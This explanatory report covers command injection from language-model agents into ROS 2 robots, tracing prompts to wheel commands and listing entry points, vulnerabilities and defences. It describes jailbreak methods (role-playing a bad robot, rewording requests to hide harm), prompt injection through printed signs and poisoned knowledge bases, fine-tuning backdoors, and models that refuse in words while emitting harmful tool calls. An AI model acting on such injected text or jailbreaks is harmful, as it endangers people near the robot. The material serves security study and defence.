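# Command injection from language-model agents into ROS 2 robots, and the safety monitors that gate movement

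## How does a sentence become a robot movement in ROS 2?

ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is open-source middleware that connects the separate programs running a robot and carries sensor readings and motor commands between them. Despite its name, it runs on top of an operating system, such as Ubuntu Linux or Windows. The newest version, Lyrical Luth, came out in May 2026, and the ROS 2 Release Team promised in *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* to support it until May 2031.

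A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to text. Developers now connect these models to ROS 2 so that people can tell a robot what to do in ordinary words. A model connected this way is an LLM agent, which means it acts by calling tools, here ones that reach a robot. Words on a sign, on a web page or spoken by a stranger can also reach the model and lead to a movement, which is called command injection. Engineers try to contain it with checks before a command is sent, monitors that watch the robot while it moves, and circuits that can stop the motors regardless of what the software does. All of these act along the path from the typed sentence to the wheels.

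### The parts of a ROS 2 system

A robot running ROS 2 is controlled by a collection of programs called nodes. The official documentation page *Nodes* advises that each node do one logical thing. In an example from TU Delft's *ROS core concepts*, a robot follows a red ball using a chain of nodes. One finds the ball in the camera image, the next turns the ball's position into a steering direction, and a motor driver turns that direction into instructions for the wheels.

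ROS 2's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* compares the three ways nodes exchange data. A topic is a named one-way stream. For example, a camera node publishes images to a topic, and any node that needs them subscribes. By convention, nodes send velocity commands for a mobile robot's base on a topic named /cmd_vel. Several nodes can publish to the same topic. A publisher gets no reply and cannot cancel a message it has sent.

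A service is a short request with a reply, such as telling a camera to start recording. An action is for jobs that take time. The client sends a goal, receives feedback while the job runs and a result at the end, and can cancel before it finishes. The documentation for Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, gives the example of asking a robot to travel 10 metres to the right.

Nodes also have parameters, which are settings such as the wheel radius that a motor controller uses. According to ROS 2's *Parameters*, every node by default offers services that let other processes read and set its parameters while it runs, although the node's code can reject a change. A wrong wheel radius makes the robot drive faster or slower than intended, even if every velocity command is normal.

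The network layer underneath is usually the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard with several implementations. ROS 2 installs one of them, Fast DDS, by default and also supports Zenoh, a lighter non-DDS protocol. DDS lets nodes find each other without a central server, so a laptop hosting the language model can connect to the robot's computer once both are on the same network. Whether a stranger's laptop can also connect depends on ROS 2's optional security features.

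### From the prompt to the wheels

Suppose an operator types "move forward one metre" to a small two-wheeled robot. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this sentence as a test task for its framework, which connects various language models to ROS 2. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) presents a simpler pipeline of three nodes, with an output format short enough to follow by hand.

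The model never receives the sentence alone. Software around it assembles a longer prompt with instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. ROSClaw adds a list of the topics, services and actions it has discovered on the robot, along with the speed limits in force (1.0 m/s forward and 1.5 radians per second of turning on the test robot). The model then generates text in a fixed format, usually JSON, which consists of named fields and their values. In the format of Xie and Wei-Kocsis, one suitable answer is:

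```
{"linear_x": 0.5, "angular_z": 0.0, "duration": 2.0}
```

This is the content of a tool call. A tool call generally names a function and its arguments, and other software runs the function; in a pipeline with only one function, the arguments are enough. Before the robot moves, a parser reads the text and extracts the three numbers. If the text is not valid JSON, the process normally ends there. Otherwise, the numbers go to a control node. The parser does not check whether they make sense, and a command to turn left has the same form as a command to drive forward.

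The control node now builds a velocity message. The traditional type, Twist, holds six numbers: linear velocity along x, y and z in metres per second, and angular velocity around the same axes in radians per second. For this request linear x is 0.5 and the other five are zero. The message has no field for distance and none for duration. The metre exists only as arithmetic in the control node:

distance = speed × time = 0.5 m/s × 2 s = 1 m

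So the control node has to time the movement and keep resending the command. The standard controller for two-wheeled bases, ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller*, treats a command as stale after half a second by default and stops the robot. One message would therefore move it about 25 cm. To cover the metre, the control node might publish the same message ten times a second for two seconds and then publish zero velocities. If it just stops publishing, the robot can keep rolling for up to another half second, adding as much as 25 cm.

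Stale commands are also the reason for a newer message type, TwistStamped, which adds a timestamp and a coordinate frame. A developer's forum post, *Twist Stamped for Velocity Commands in NAV2*, argues that the timestamp makes it safer to detect commands delayed by a congested connection. The migration has been uneven. The controller in the 2025 release of ROS 2 takes only the stamped type, while ros2_control's older version for the Humble release accepts either, depending on a setting. PAL Robotics' *mobile_base_controller*, the documentation for a commercial robot base, still describes plain Twist.

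The base controller is the last ROS 2 program before the motors. It uses linear x and angular z and ignores the other four numbers. With forward speed v, turning rate ω, wheel separation L and wheel radius r, the wheel speeds are

left = (v − ωL/2) / r  and  right = (v + ωL/2) / r

The example configuration in ros2_control has wheels of 2 cm radius set 40 cm apart. At 0.5 m/s with no turning, both wheels spin at 25 radians per second, or about four revolutions per second. Over two seconds, each wheel turns through 50 radians and the robot moves 50 × 0.02 m, which is the one metre the operator asked for. If the message had instead specified a turning rate of 1.57 radians per second and no forward speed, the wheels would have spun in opposite directions at 15.7 radians per second, and the robot would have turned 90 degrees to the left after one second.

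Real robots miss the target slightly because they need time to speed up and their wheels slip. Cardenas and colleagues measured errors of 6 to 19 cm on direct commands of this kind, which is tolerable for most purposes. More worryingly, ros2_control leaves the controller's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk unset by default. If the model had written 5.0 instead of 0.5, an unconfigured controller would not have reduced it, and the robot would have gone as fast as its motors allowed.

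### Three ways to connect the model

In the pipeline above, the model sets the robot's velocity and how long it moves, and no other program plans a path. If a chair is 60 cm ahead, the robot hits it unless the model checked the sensors first or a later stage intervenes.

In a second design, the model supplies only the destination. Clearpath Robotics' *Nav2 ROS Actions*, a tutorial for the company's robots, shows how a client sends a goal to Nav2 through an action named navigate_to_pose. The goal holds a position on the map and an orientation. For "move forward one metre", the software adds an offset to the robot's current position, so a robot at (3, 2) facing along the x axis gets the goal (4, 2). Nav2 then plans a route around known obstacles, computes the velocities and reports the remaining distance as the robot moves. Arms work similarly. The model outputs a target position for the gripper,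 and a motion planner works out how each joint should move.

This lets the model choose where the robot goes but takes away most of its control over how the robot gets there. That reduces what can go wrong, but a planner that avoids every obstacle will still drive the robot into the wrong room if the model chooses the wrong destination. The goal message also has a field for a behaviour tree, the structure that sets which steps Nav2 tries and what it does when one fails. If software lets the model fill in every field, the model regains some control over how the robot moves.

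In the third design, the model writes a program, often in Python, and an interpreter runs it. *Code as Policies*, which Cardenas and colleagues cite among earlier language-guided systems, is an example. For the one-metre request, a good program would publish a velocity, read the robot's estimate of how far it has gone, and stop at one metre, which is better than relying on elapsed time. The program can loop and react to sensors without calling the model each time. However, the model's output can now affect anything the program has permission to access, which may include other topics, parameters, files and the network. A speed limit is also harder to check in a program than in a JSON command, because there is no single field to inspect.

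Many systems mix these designs. In experiments on a wheeled robot, Cardenas and colleagues let the model publish velocities and send Nav2 goals, but blocked service calls and parameter writes.

### Frameworks that do the connecting

The best-documented framework is ROSA, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the model reasons about the request, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it has an answer or reaches a set number of rounds. The tools are Python functions, and developers can add their own for a particular robot. The paper presents ROSA as an operator's interface to the robot's existing functions, which makes it closer to the second design than the first. It reports demonstrations on a four-legged robot in an outdoor test yard, a second robot in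 a laboratory and a third in simulation. The code is public (NASA JPL, *ROSA*) and works with both ROS 1 and ROS 2.

ROSA's default safety is less clear. Royce and colleagues describe parameter validation and mechanisms that prevent unsafe actions, but Cardenas and colleagues, who used ROSA for comparison in 2026, list it as having no safety hooks. The two groups may be counting different things. Checks inside individual tools protect those tools, and a new tool has only the checks its developer writes.

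Cardenas and colleagues describe ROS-LLM, a 2024 framework, as combining behaviour trees with reflection, meaning that the model reviews how a task went and revises its plan. Their 2026 comparison lists no safety hooks for it either.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes it as a replacement for separate integrations in every application. A program that offers tools, called an MCP server, publishes a list of them that the agent can look up while running. An MCP bridge to ROS is a server whose tools publish to topics, call services or send action goals. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) argues for using MCP in manufacturing, where a model could discover and call the functions of a robotic cell without custom code for each.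 Each tool comes with a free-text description, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that the agent reads these descriptions as trusted context before it writes the arguments of a call. This matters for security because whoever writes a description can influence the command.

MCP has alternatives. *Robot Context Protocol (RCP)* (2025) proposes a robot-specific layer that hides a robot's internal control loops behind web interfaces. *LEO-RobotAgent* (2025) runs the agent as ROS nodes and sends even the dialogue over ROS topics.

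### Why the model cannot do the steering

Language models respond slowly relative to a robot's movement. Cardenas and colleagues measured an average of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per model turn, depending on the model, while the connection to the robot added only 5 to 10 milliseconds. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.65 to 1.15 m during an average turn. A two-second drive is nearly or completely over before the model can respond to something that appeared at the start. Tasks with several steps took 6 to 15 turns, or tens of seconds.

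Xie and Wei-Kocsis used smaller models on local hardware to reduce the time from user input to motion to under one second. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s can still travel up to half a metre in that time. Obstacle avoidance, force control and walking balance need control loops faster than about 100 milliseconds, in which the same robot would travel 5 cm. An arm pressing against a person also cannot wait a second for its next instruction. Dedicated controllers therefore handle these jobs, while the language model selects what the robot should attempt next.

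### Injection, jailbreaks and ordinary mistakes

A robot can drive where it should not for several reasons, and the differences matter for the defence. The most common reason is model error, which involves no attacker. The operator asks for one metre, and the model writes the wrong number or picks the wrong tool. In tests by Cardenas and colleagues, four models from early 2026 completed 84% to 98% of direct commands, but only 46% to 74% of tasks with several steps. Some failures were as simple as text in a field that needed a number.

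In a jailbreak, the person giving the instructions is the attacker, and words the request so that the model does something its training or instructions forbid. In prompt injection, the operator makes an honest request, but the model follows instructions that someone else has hidden in other content it reads. Clearpath's tutorial mentions, as a possible use, that a robot could choose its goal by reading a sign through its camera. An attacker could then redirect the robot with a printed sign.

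Command injection is a broader term for untrusted text or data becoming a command that the robot executes. It can happen through prompt injection, or through a jailbreak by someone who has no right to command the robot, such as a passer-by talking to a delivery robot. It can also happen without any decision by the model. If a program pastes a room name into a shell command without checking it, a crafted name can run as a separate command. A prompt injection that the model reads and ignores does not become a command injection.

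The six numbers in a velocity message on /cmd_vel look the same whether they came from an honest request, a mistake or an attack. This makes accidents harder to investigate, but it also means that a protection late in the path can work without knowing what caused the command.

### Where the protections sit

A pre-execution gate runs after the parser and before the first message goes to the robot. It allows, blocks or defers each command. For example, ROSClaw's validator rejects a velocity above the limit. In the second design, the gate checks the goal before Nav2 receives it, while in the third it must check the program before the interpreter starts.

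A runtime monitor works after the command has been sent. It might sit between /cmd_vel and the base controller and lower the speed when a laser scanner detects a person nearby. It must run in under 100 milliseconds, so it can't query a language model each time. The half-second timeout in the base controller is a very simple monitor of this kind.

An interlock acts at the motors and prevents motion unless a physical condition holds. The usual example is a switch on the door of a robot cell, wired to cut motor power whenever the door is open.

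Each safeguard's position also determines what it misses. A gate inside the agent's software checks only the commands that pass through the agent. Several nodes can publish to /cmd_vel, so another program on the network may be able to send velocities that bypass the gate. A monitor placed directly before the base controller receives commands from both sources, provided that no node can reach the controller through another topic. The door switch doesn't read messages, so no message can prevent it from cutting the power.

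## Where can untrusted input turn into a command?

A check can stop only the input that passes through it, so protecting a robot requires a list of the routes by which input can cause movement. The most obvious is the operator's text box. Others include a camera, a web service, a Bluetooth setup menu or another program on the network, and some of these bypass the language model.

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) list the places where untrusted input could turn into a command in a robot that gets its plans from a model in the cloud. The paper is a threat model, a structured search through a design for places where an attacker could interfere. They did not attack a real robot, and they name tests on one as a next step. The paper traces the paths an attack could take but does not estimate how often one would succeed.

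### Two boundaries and six crossings

The modeled robot is a single ground vehicle. A nearby computer, the edge server, adds camera images and sensor readings to the operator's request and sends them as a prompt to the cloud model. The cloud model returns a plan, which the edge server turns into commands and sends to the robot over a wireless link.

Nagaraja and colleagues draw one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. Inside a boundary, the components can rely on each other to some degree. The operator, the cloud model and the physical surroundings are all outside. So are a camera mounted in the workspace and any external services that supply maps, weather or other information. Data crosses at six places:

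- between the operator and the edge server
- between the edge server and the cloud model, where prompts leave and plans return
- from the workspace camera to the edge server
- between the external services and either the edge server or the cloud model
- between the edge server and the robot, over the wireless link
- between the robot and its surroundings, through its sensors and motors

They checked each crossing for the STRIDE threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone can later deny what they did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They also sorted the threats into three kinds. Conventional cyber threats include stolen passwords and intercepted traffic. Adversarial threats are inputs that make a perception model misread the world, such as a printed patch that hides a person from an object detector. Conversational threats use language to mislead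 the model, as prompt injection and jailbreaks do.

The three kinds occur at the same crossings. An attacker on the wireless link can alter a command, replay an old one that is no longer safe, or distort the sensor data going back so that the software misclassifies an object. If the robot's camera has seen a sign with instructions on it, those words also travel back over this link into the next prompt. Encrypting the link would deal with the altered commands but would not stop the words on the sign from reaching the prompt.

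Nagaraja and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted adviser whose answers may be wrong or hostile, but they leave out attackers who tamper with its training. Xie and Wei-Kocsis study an attack of that kind, in which someone plants a backdoor while fine-tuning a model and it changes the robot's commands when a trigger appears. They point out that most defences look for manipulated prompts at run time, which doesn't help much if the backdoor is already in the model.

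ROS 2 adds its own entry points. Before language models, a false message on a sensor topic might have misled one control node. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that software may now convert that message to text and give it to the model as evidence. The model may then base a whole plan on it. *RIPA* (2026) demonstrates this kind of attack in simulation, using false laser-scanner data on a ROS 2 network with its security features switched off. The official ROS 2 threat model, which *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) summarises, also lists exposed debug ports, unsecured DDS domains and firmware updates.

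### Three attack chains and the checks they lack

Nagaraja and colleagues follow three attacks from the point of entry to the motors.

The shortest path begins with a malicious operator, or someone using an operator's account, who types a harmful instruction. The user interface checks the form of the request but cannot judge its intent. The edge server then puts the instruction into a prompt with the safety rules and a description of the scene. The model may follow the instruction instead of the rules and return an unsafe plan. If it does, the edge server looks up each step in its library of skills and sends the commands.

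This system has no independent check on whether the plan is safe. Every component before the motors either passes the text along or checks only its syntax, so safety depends entirely on the model's training, which the attacker is trying to defeat. This is true of the modelled design, but real systems vary. ROSClaw's speed limit, for instance, would block some unsafe plans of this kind, but not a slow drive into a restricted area.

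In the camera attack, someone places text or a specially made image where the workspace camera can see it. A vision program turns the picture into a scene description, which goes into the prompt. A misleading image might have made a robot with an older perception system mistake one object for another, but here it can become an instruction, because the prompt doesn't reliably separate words found in the scene from the operator's words. Labelling the source of each passage would help, but a model can still follow text labelled as coming from the scene, so it is safer to check the resulting plan as well.

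An attack through provider-side tool use is harder to spot. Some cloud models can call outside services while they prepare an answer. Suppose the model consults a site's knowledge base, where an attacker has added a false notice that a new policy suspends obstacle avoidance in this area. The model may then plan movements without obstacle avoidance. The lookup happens on the provider's side, so the edge server can't inspect the notice before it influences the plan, and may not even know that the model looked anything up. One remedy is to turn off the provider's tools and route all lookups through the edge server, where software can log and filter them.

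All three attacks must pass through the edge server to reach the robot, so the point just before dispatch is a good place for a gate. One check there can inspect plans that result from a typed request, a sign or a poisoned database entry. Because it inspects only the resulting plan, it cannot distinguish a plan that came from the operator from one that came from a sign.

Nagaraja and colleagues note that if hostile text gets into the system's stored memory, it can return in later prompts after the attacker has left. They also note that no component in their model keeps tamper-evident logs, so after a collision investigators could not tell whether the operator, the language model, a sensor or someone on the network caused it.

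Running the model on the robot removes the network links that carry prompts and plans. The sign and the malicious operator are still there.

### When software runs text as code

The attacks above work by persuading the model, whereas code injection happens when a program receives text that should be data and passes it to something that executes it.

Suppose a robot announces its destination by passing the name of the room to a speech program through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands on Linux. If the name is "kitchen; lobby", the shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command. It runs the speech program, which announces the kitchen, and then tries to run a program called lobby. This produces an error message because no such program exists, but an attacker could put the name of a real program after the semicolon, and the shell would run it.

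Python's eval function has a similar problem. It evaluates text as a Python expression, so users can write pi/2 instead of 1.5708, but it will run far more than arithmetic. A launch file lists the programs, called nodes, that ROS should start and their settings, so it is also dangerous if untrusted text can add to it.

A language model can supply the dangerous text in any of these cases. It may do so by accident, or because a web page told it to. The repairs do not depend on the reason:

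- **Quoting** tells the shell to treat everything between two marks as a single piece of data. The software must also escape any quotation marks inside the value, or the value can end the quotation early. Developers forget this often enough that quoting is the least dependable repair.
- **Avoiding the shell** removes the interpreter. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), an advisory about a tool server for language models, recommends replacing the JavaScript function exec with execFile. The developer fixes the program in advance, and each argument arrives as a separate item, so a semicolon is only a character. An argument that starts with a dash might still act as an option. The advisory recommends a double dash before the untrusted values, which marks the end of the options.
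- **Typed interfaces** limit what a field can contain. A field for a floating-point number can hold 0.5 or 500 but not a program. For a room name, the software can accept only names from a fixed list.

Each repair keeps the text from being interpreted as code, however cleverly it is worded. Very few defences against language-model attacks work regardless of the attacker's wording.

The exception is the design in which the model writes a Python program for the robot. The software is supposed to run that text, so quoting it would keep the program from running. Developers instead have to limit what the program can reach, for example by running it in an isolated environment with a few approved robot functions and no general access to files or the network.

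### Documented cases in ROS 1, ROS 2 and vendor software

The clearest flaws in ROS itself are in ROS 1, the older generation. *CVE-2024-39835*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how the roslaunch tool passed user-supplied values to eval before starting a node. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, published the flaw in July 2025, according to GCVE (2025), another public vulnerability catalogue.

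Three related tools, rosparam, rostopic and rosbag, evaluated input as Python code. GCVE records that rosparam did this to parameter values while converting angles, so setting a parameter could run code. GCVE also lists the flaw in rostopic's echo command, which evaluated expressions for filtering messages. Rapid7's *CVE-2024-41148* (2025) describes the same flaw in rostopic's hz command, which measures how often messages arrive, and Rapid7's *CVE-2025-3753* (2025) describes it in the filter command of rosbag, a tool for recorded data.

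All five flaws affect ROS 1 Noetic and earlier. Ubuntu has issued patched packages for at least some of them, but ROS 1 has reached end of life and the general advice is to move to ROS 2. The risk is limited because an attacker usually needs local access, and the rosbag flaw also requires user interaction. A language-model agent weakens that protection because it can run local commands using text from a remote source. ROSA still supports ROS 1, so an agent could run on an affected system, though the advisories don't describe such a case.

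Similar claims about ROS 2 have been withdrawn or disputed. NVD's *CVE-2023-51202* concerned command injection in the Foxy release, but the organisation that assigned the number withdrew it for lack of reasonable evidence. Multiple third parties dispute another Foxy claim, NVD's *CVE-2023-51197*, for the same reason. They also dispute a claim about the Humble release in Tenable's *CVE-2024-29443*. The presence of these numbers in a security scanner's results does not show that an installation is vulnerable. However, a developer can easily write a ROS 2 node that passes message text to a shell, and the middleware won't prevent it.

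The most serious cases are in vendors' own code. Unitree, a Chinese robot manufacturer, lets owners configure a robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, reports that Unitree's software put the network name and password into a shell command without escaping them. The command ran as root, the account with full control over the computer. The robots required authentication, but a related flaw made it trivial to bypass, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could run any command. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) reports that the flaw affects the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids because they share firmware.

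None of this required a language model. According to researchers quoted in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an infected robot could also look for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them. The people who found the flaw contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published their findings in September, after the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

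In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU. One starts over Bluetooth and again uses the Wi-Fi settings, this time with an oversized password, as Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports. The Hacker News could not confirm a firmware release that fixed either flaw (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

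Industrial arms can have the same kind of flaw. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes command injection in the Dashboard Server, a network interface in its PolyScope 5 software. If the owner had enabled the interface, anyone who could reach it could run operating-system commands without logging in. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Universal Robots fixed it in version 5.25.1 and knew of no public exploitation when it published the advisory in May 2026.

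### Flaws in the bridges to language models

ROS-MCP-Server is the closest thing to a general-purpose bridge between language models and ROS. Socket's listing of the package, *ros-mcp*, shows that a model can use it to set parameters as well as to access topics, services and actions. There doesn't seem to be a public advisory against it, but that may just mean few people have examined it.

Comparable servers for other software have had security flaws. One for the Godot game engine passed a project path to a shell until its developers fixed it in version 0.1.1, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25546*. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) analysed 67,057 tool servers from six public registries. Their scanner identified 833 (about 1.2%) as vulnerable and flagged 18 for suspicious descriptions. They also found that weak ownership checks at the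 registries let attackers take over servers, and that the programs using these servers carry out the model's choices without independently verifying them.

ROS-MCP-Server reaches the robot through rosbridge, a node that lets outside programs exchange ROS messages. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a maker of warehouse robots, had left this interface and the ROS 1 master open without authentication. MiR acknowledges in *PSA-004* that an attacker could use them to take control of a robot. This weakness was in a vendor's ROS 1 product and involved no code injection, but a developer who opens a bridge for a language model can create the same one. An attacker could then connect directly and send commands without having to persuade the model.

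### When the command is perfectly valid

Suppose a developer keeps the model's output away from any shell, gives every field a type and makes the parser reject anything malformed. An attacker could still get the model to send a command to move forward at 0.5 m/s for two seconds. The parser would correctly accept it, because operators routinely ask for that movement.

Whether a movement is dangerous depends on where the robot is. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move forward", which is fine in open space but could be disastrous near a cliff or a person. A chatbot filter can block some text wherever it appears, but a robot's command has to be judged against the robot's position, its load and the people nearby, which the command doesn't include.

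A strict format makes some attacks fail. Huang and colleagues report that older jailbreak techniques often produce plans that the robot cannot execute, because they contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. How much protection this gives has to be judged from the attack experiments. A tool description probably reduces that protection, because it gives the model the exact list of functions and instructions for filling in their fields.

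Huang and colleagues also describe how a model may refuse in words while still producing the harmful commands. Software that reads only the conversational reply would treat this as a refusal, so the check has to examine the tool call.

Parameters show how well-formed input can cause trouble without any unusual velocity. In the ros2_control example from earlier, the wheels have a radius of 2 cm. Suppose someone sets the parameter to 1 cm, which is a valid number, and the controller accepts the change. For a command of 0.5 m/s it now calculates

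0.5 / 0.01 = 50 radians per second

but the real wheels are still 2 cm in radius, so the robot moves at 50 × 0.02 = 1 m/s. Every message on /cmd_vel still contains 0.5. If the software estimates speed from wheel rotation and the same wrong radius, it reports 0.5 as well. Only a measurement that doesn't depend on that parameter, such as one from a laser scanner, would reveal the error.

Attackers can combine prompt injection with code injection. Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server* explains that prompt injection could make a model send the request that triggers a flaw in a tool server. Imperva sells security products and has an interest in the threat, but the reasoning is sound. Avoiding the shell in the tool server would prevent the takeover of the computer, but the model would still be following the attacker and could use the robot's ordinary tools to do harm.

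Reports of an attack don't always make clear which flaw it exploited. At the GEEKCon competition in Shanghai in 2025, two researchers from the security group Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid with a spoken command. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) attributes this to a flaw in the robot's built-in language-model agent. The speech may have steered the model's output or reached unsafe code behind the model, and the two flaws would need different repairs. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a takeover that one of the researchers demonstrated to a reporter. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Darknavy says a hacker first gains remote control and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly, at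 which point a gate in the agent's software can't stop the robot.

### How the OWASP categories fit

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. Nagaraja and colleagues apply six of them to their robot. Three of the six directly concern how a prompt becomes a movement, and the others concern leaked information and uncontrolled use of resources.

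**Prompt injection** (LLM01 in the list) covers the input, including both an operator's hostile request and instructions hidden in a sign or a web page. This report uses the term more narrowly and calls an operator's hostile request a jailbreak.

**Improper output handling** (LLM05) means that software uses the model's answer without adequate checks, for example by letting its text reach a shell. Nagaraja and colleagues also apply the term to a valid plan that orders maximum speed in a confined space. The category therefore covers both malformed and well-formed commands, and a developer who has fixed the shell problem may wrongly think they have dealt with all of it.

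**Excessive agency** (LLM06) means the model can do more than its task requires. A parcel-delivery robot needs navigation goals but does not need to change its wheel radius. Cardenas and colleagues reduced this risk on their wheeled robot by blocking service calls and parameter writes.

A single incident can combine three weaknesses. A sign leads the model to try to change a parameter, the agent has a tool for doing so, and the software forwards the call without checking the value. Developers have limited control over how a model responds to what it reads. They have much more control over which tools it gets and what happens to its output, so it makes sense to start there.

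The table brings the entry points together with the checks that have a chance of noticing an attack.

| Entry point | Who controls it | What it can change | Which kind of check can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed or spoken request | The operator, someone using a stolen account, or a passer-by if the robot listens to anyone | The goal, the speed or the choice of tool | User permissions; a gate on the resulting command or plan |
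| Signs and objects in view | Anyone who can place something near the robot or a camera | The scene description, and through it the plan | A gate on the plan; encryption can't help with a real sign |
| Web pages, databases and tool replies | The service's owner, or someone who has broken into it | The facts and instructions behind the plan | A content filter if the lookup passes through the owner's software; otherwise only a gate on the plan |
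| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes or takes over the tool server | Which tool the model calls, and with what arguments | Review before installation; a gate on each tool call |
| Connection to the cloud model | An attacker on the network | The prompt or the entire plan | Authentication and encryption; a gate on the returned plan |
| Sensor topics | Any program that can publish to them | What the model and the controllers take to be true | ROS 2 access control; comparison with an independent sensor |
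| /cmd_vel | Any program that can publish to it | The robot's velocity, without involving the model | ROS 2 access control; a runtime monitor directly before the base controller |
| Parameters | Any program that can call the node's parameter services | How the robot carries out normal commands | Access control and limits on values; a speed measurement that doesn't use the same parameter |
| Text that reaches a shell or eval | Whoever supplies the text, including the model | Anything the program's account can access | Code review and strict input types; isolation limits the damage |
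| Bluetooth setup, debug ports and firmware updates | Someone within radio range, on the network or at the robot, depending on the interface | The whole computer, including its software checks | Authentication at the interface; after a takeover, only protections outside that computer |

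## What have attack experiments shown?

Researchers have used typed requests, printed notes, speech, false sensor data and poisoned models to attack robots that take orders from a language model. Most of the attacks worked, some nearly every time. The success rates are hard to compare because each study defines success differently. In some, the model only had to write a harmful plan. In others, a simulated robot had to drive to the wrong place, and in a few cases a real arm, robot dog or small car moved.

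### Jailbreaks from 2024

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues presented RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks. One language model writes a request and sends it to the robot's model. Another scores the reply for harm, and a third checks whether the robot could execute it. The first model then uses the scores to rewrite the request and tries again, up to ten times.

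The RoboPAIR attack was tested on three systems with different levels of access. NVIDIA's Dolphins, a self-driving model, is open, so the attacker could see everything. On a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a GPT-4o planner, the attacker knew the system's instructions and design but had no access to the low-level controllers. The Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog connected to ChatGPT, accepted only voice requests. Each system was tested on seven harmful actions, with five trials per action. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on each system, while plain harmful requests succeeded in 5 on Dolphins, 1 on the Jackal and 3 on the Go2. Dolphins only had to describe a dangerous manoeuvre for a video clip, so no car moved.

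A much simpler method worked almost as well. After the model refused, the researchers asked for the same movements without mentioning the harmful purpose, and this succeeded in 35, 32 and 34 of 35 trials. Walking forward a metre and sitting down is a normal request for a robot dog, and is dangerous only if the dog is carrying a bomb. Huang and colleagues object that methods like RoboPAIR need a lot of computing and significant access to the target model. That is a fair criticism of the automated search, but rewording a request requires neither.

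*BadRobot* (2024) tested attackers who could only talk to the robot and knew nothing about its model. Without any trick, GPT-4-turbo produced the harmful action for 25% of the benchmark's 277 harmful requests. This rose to 83% when the attacker asked the model to play a bad robot, and to 65% when the attacker reworded the request so that it no longer sounded harmful. The same two tricks worked less often on the newer GPT-4o, at 45% and 49%.

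The researchers then repeated the test on two real robot arms controlled by GPT-4-turbo, with 35 evaluations per attack. On average, the arms carried out the harmful command in about 69% of cases, compared with 23% for plain requests. The researchers write that to cause real harm, an attacker would also need physical access to the robot, a carefully written prompt, a robot without basic safety monitoring, and something dangerous within its reach.

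Both studies also found that chatbot jailbreaks work poorly against robots. PAIR, the chatbot method from which RoboPAIR was developed, succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials on the Jackal. In *BadRobot*, ready-made chatbot jailbreaks did worse than asking directly. Attacks written for robots did not have this weakness. RoboPAIR's attacking model received a list of the robot's functions, which is roughly what a tool description contains.

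### Printed notes in view of the camera

An attacker who can't give a robot orders, as a jailbreak requires, may still be able to leave a misleading note where its camera will see it. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) tested such notes on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The task was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The researchers put one of 20 misleading notes on the table, photographed the scene from above, and asked the model which item to pick up and where to put it.

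The experiment included 5,670 trials, some of which used a harmless note as a control. An attack counted as successful if the model chose the item and basket that the note called for. Attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The robot arm never moved, and the worst choice the model could make was to put a banana in the wrong basket.

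Both models followed the notes more often when the operator's orders were more detailed. Gemini followed them in 21.3% of trials when the operator only named the blue basket as the destination for a fruit, and in 41.2% when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule. GPT-4o's rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8%. Stating a rule may give a note something to amend, though the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

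In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation of its choice referred to the note, so the models rarely followed one by accident. When attacks failed, Gemini's responses tended to mention the note and reject it, while GPT-4o tended not to detect it. GPT-4o's resistance may therefore be less dependable, since better image recognition would remove it.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three defences. A warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a two-stage check was 85% to 100% effective. Masking all text in the picture before it reached the model worked every time, but a robot that has to read parcel labels can't use that defence.

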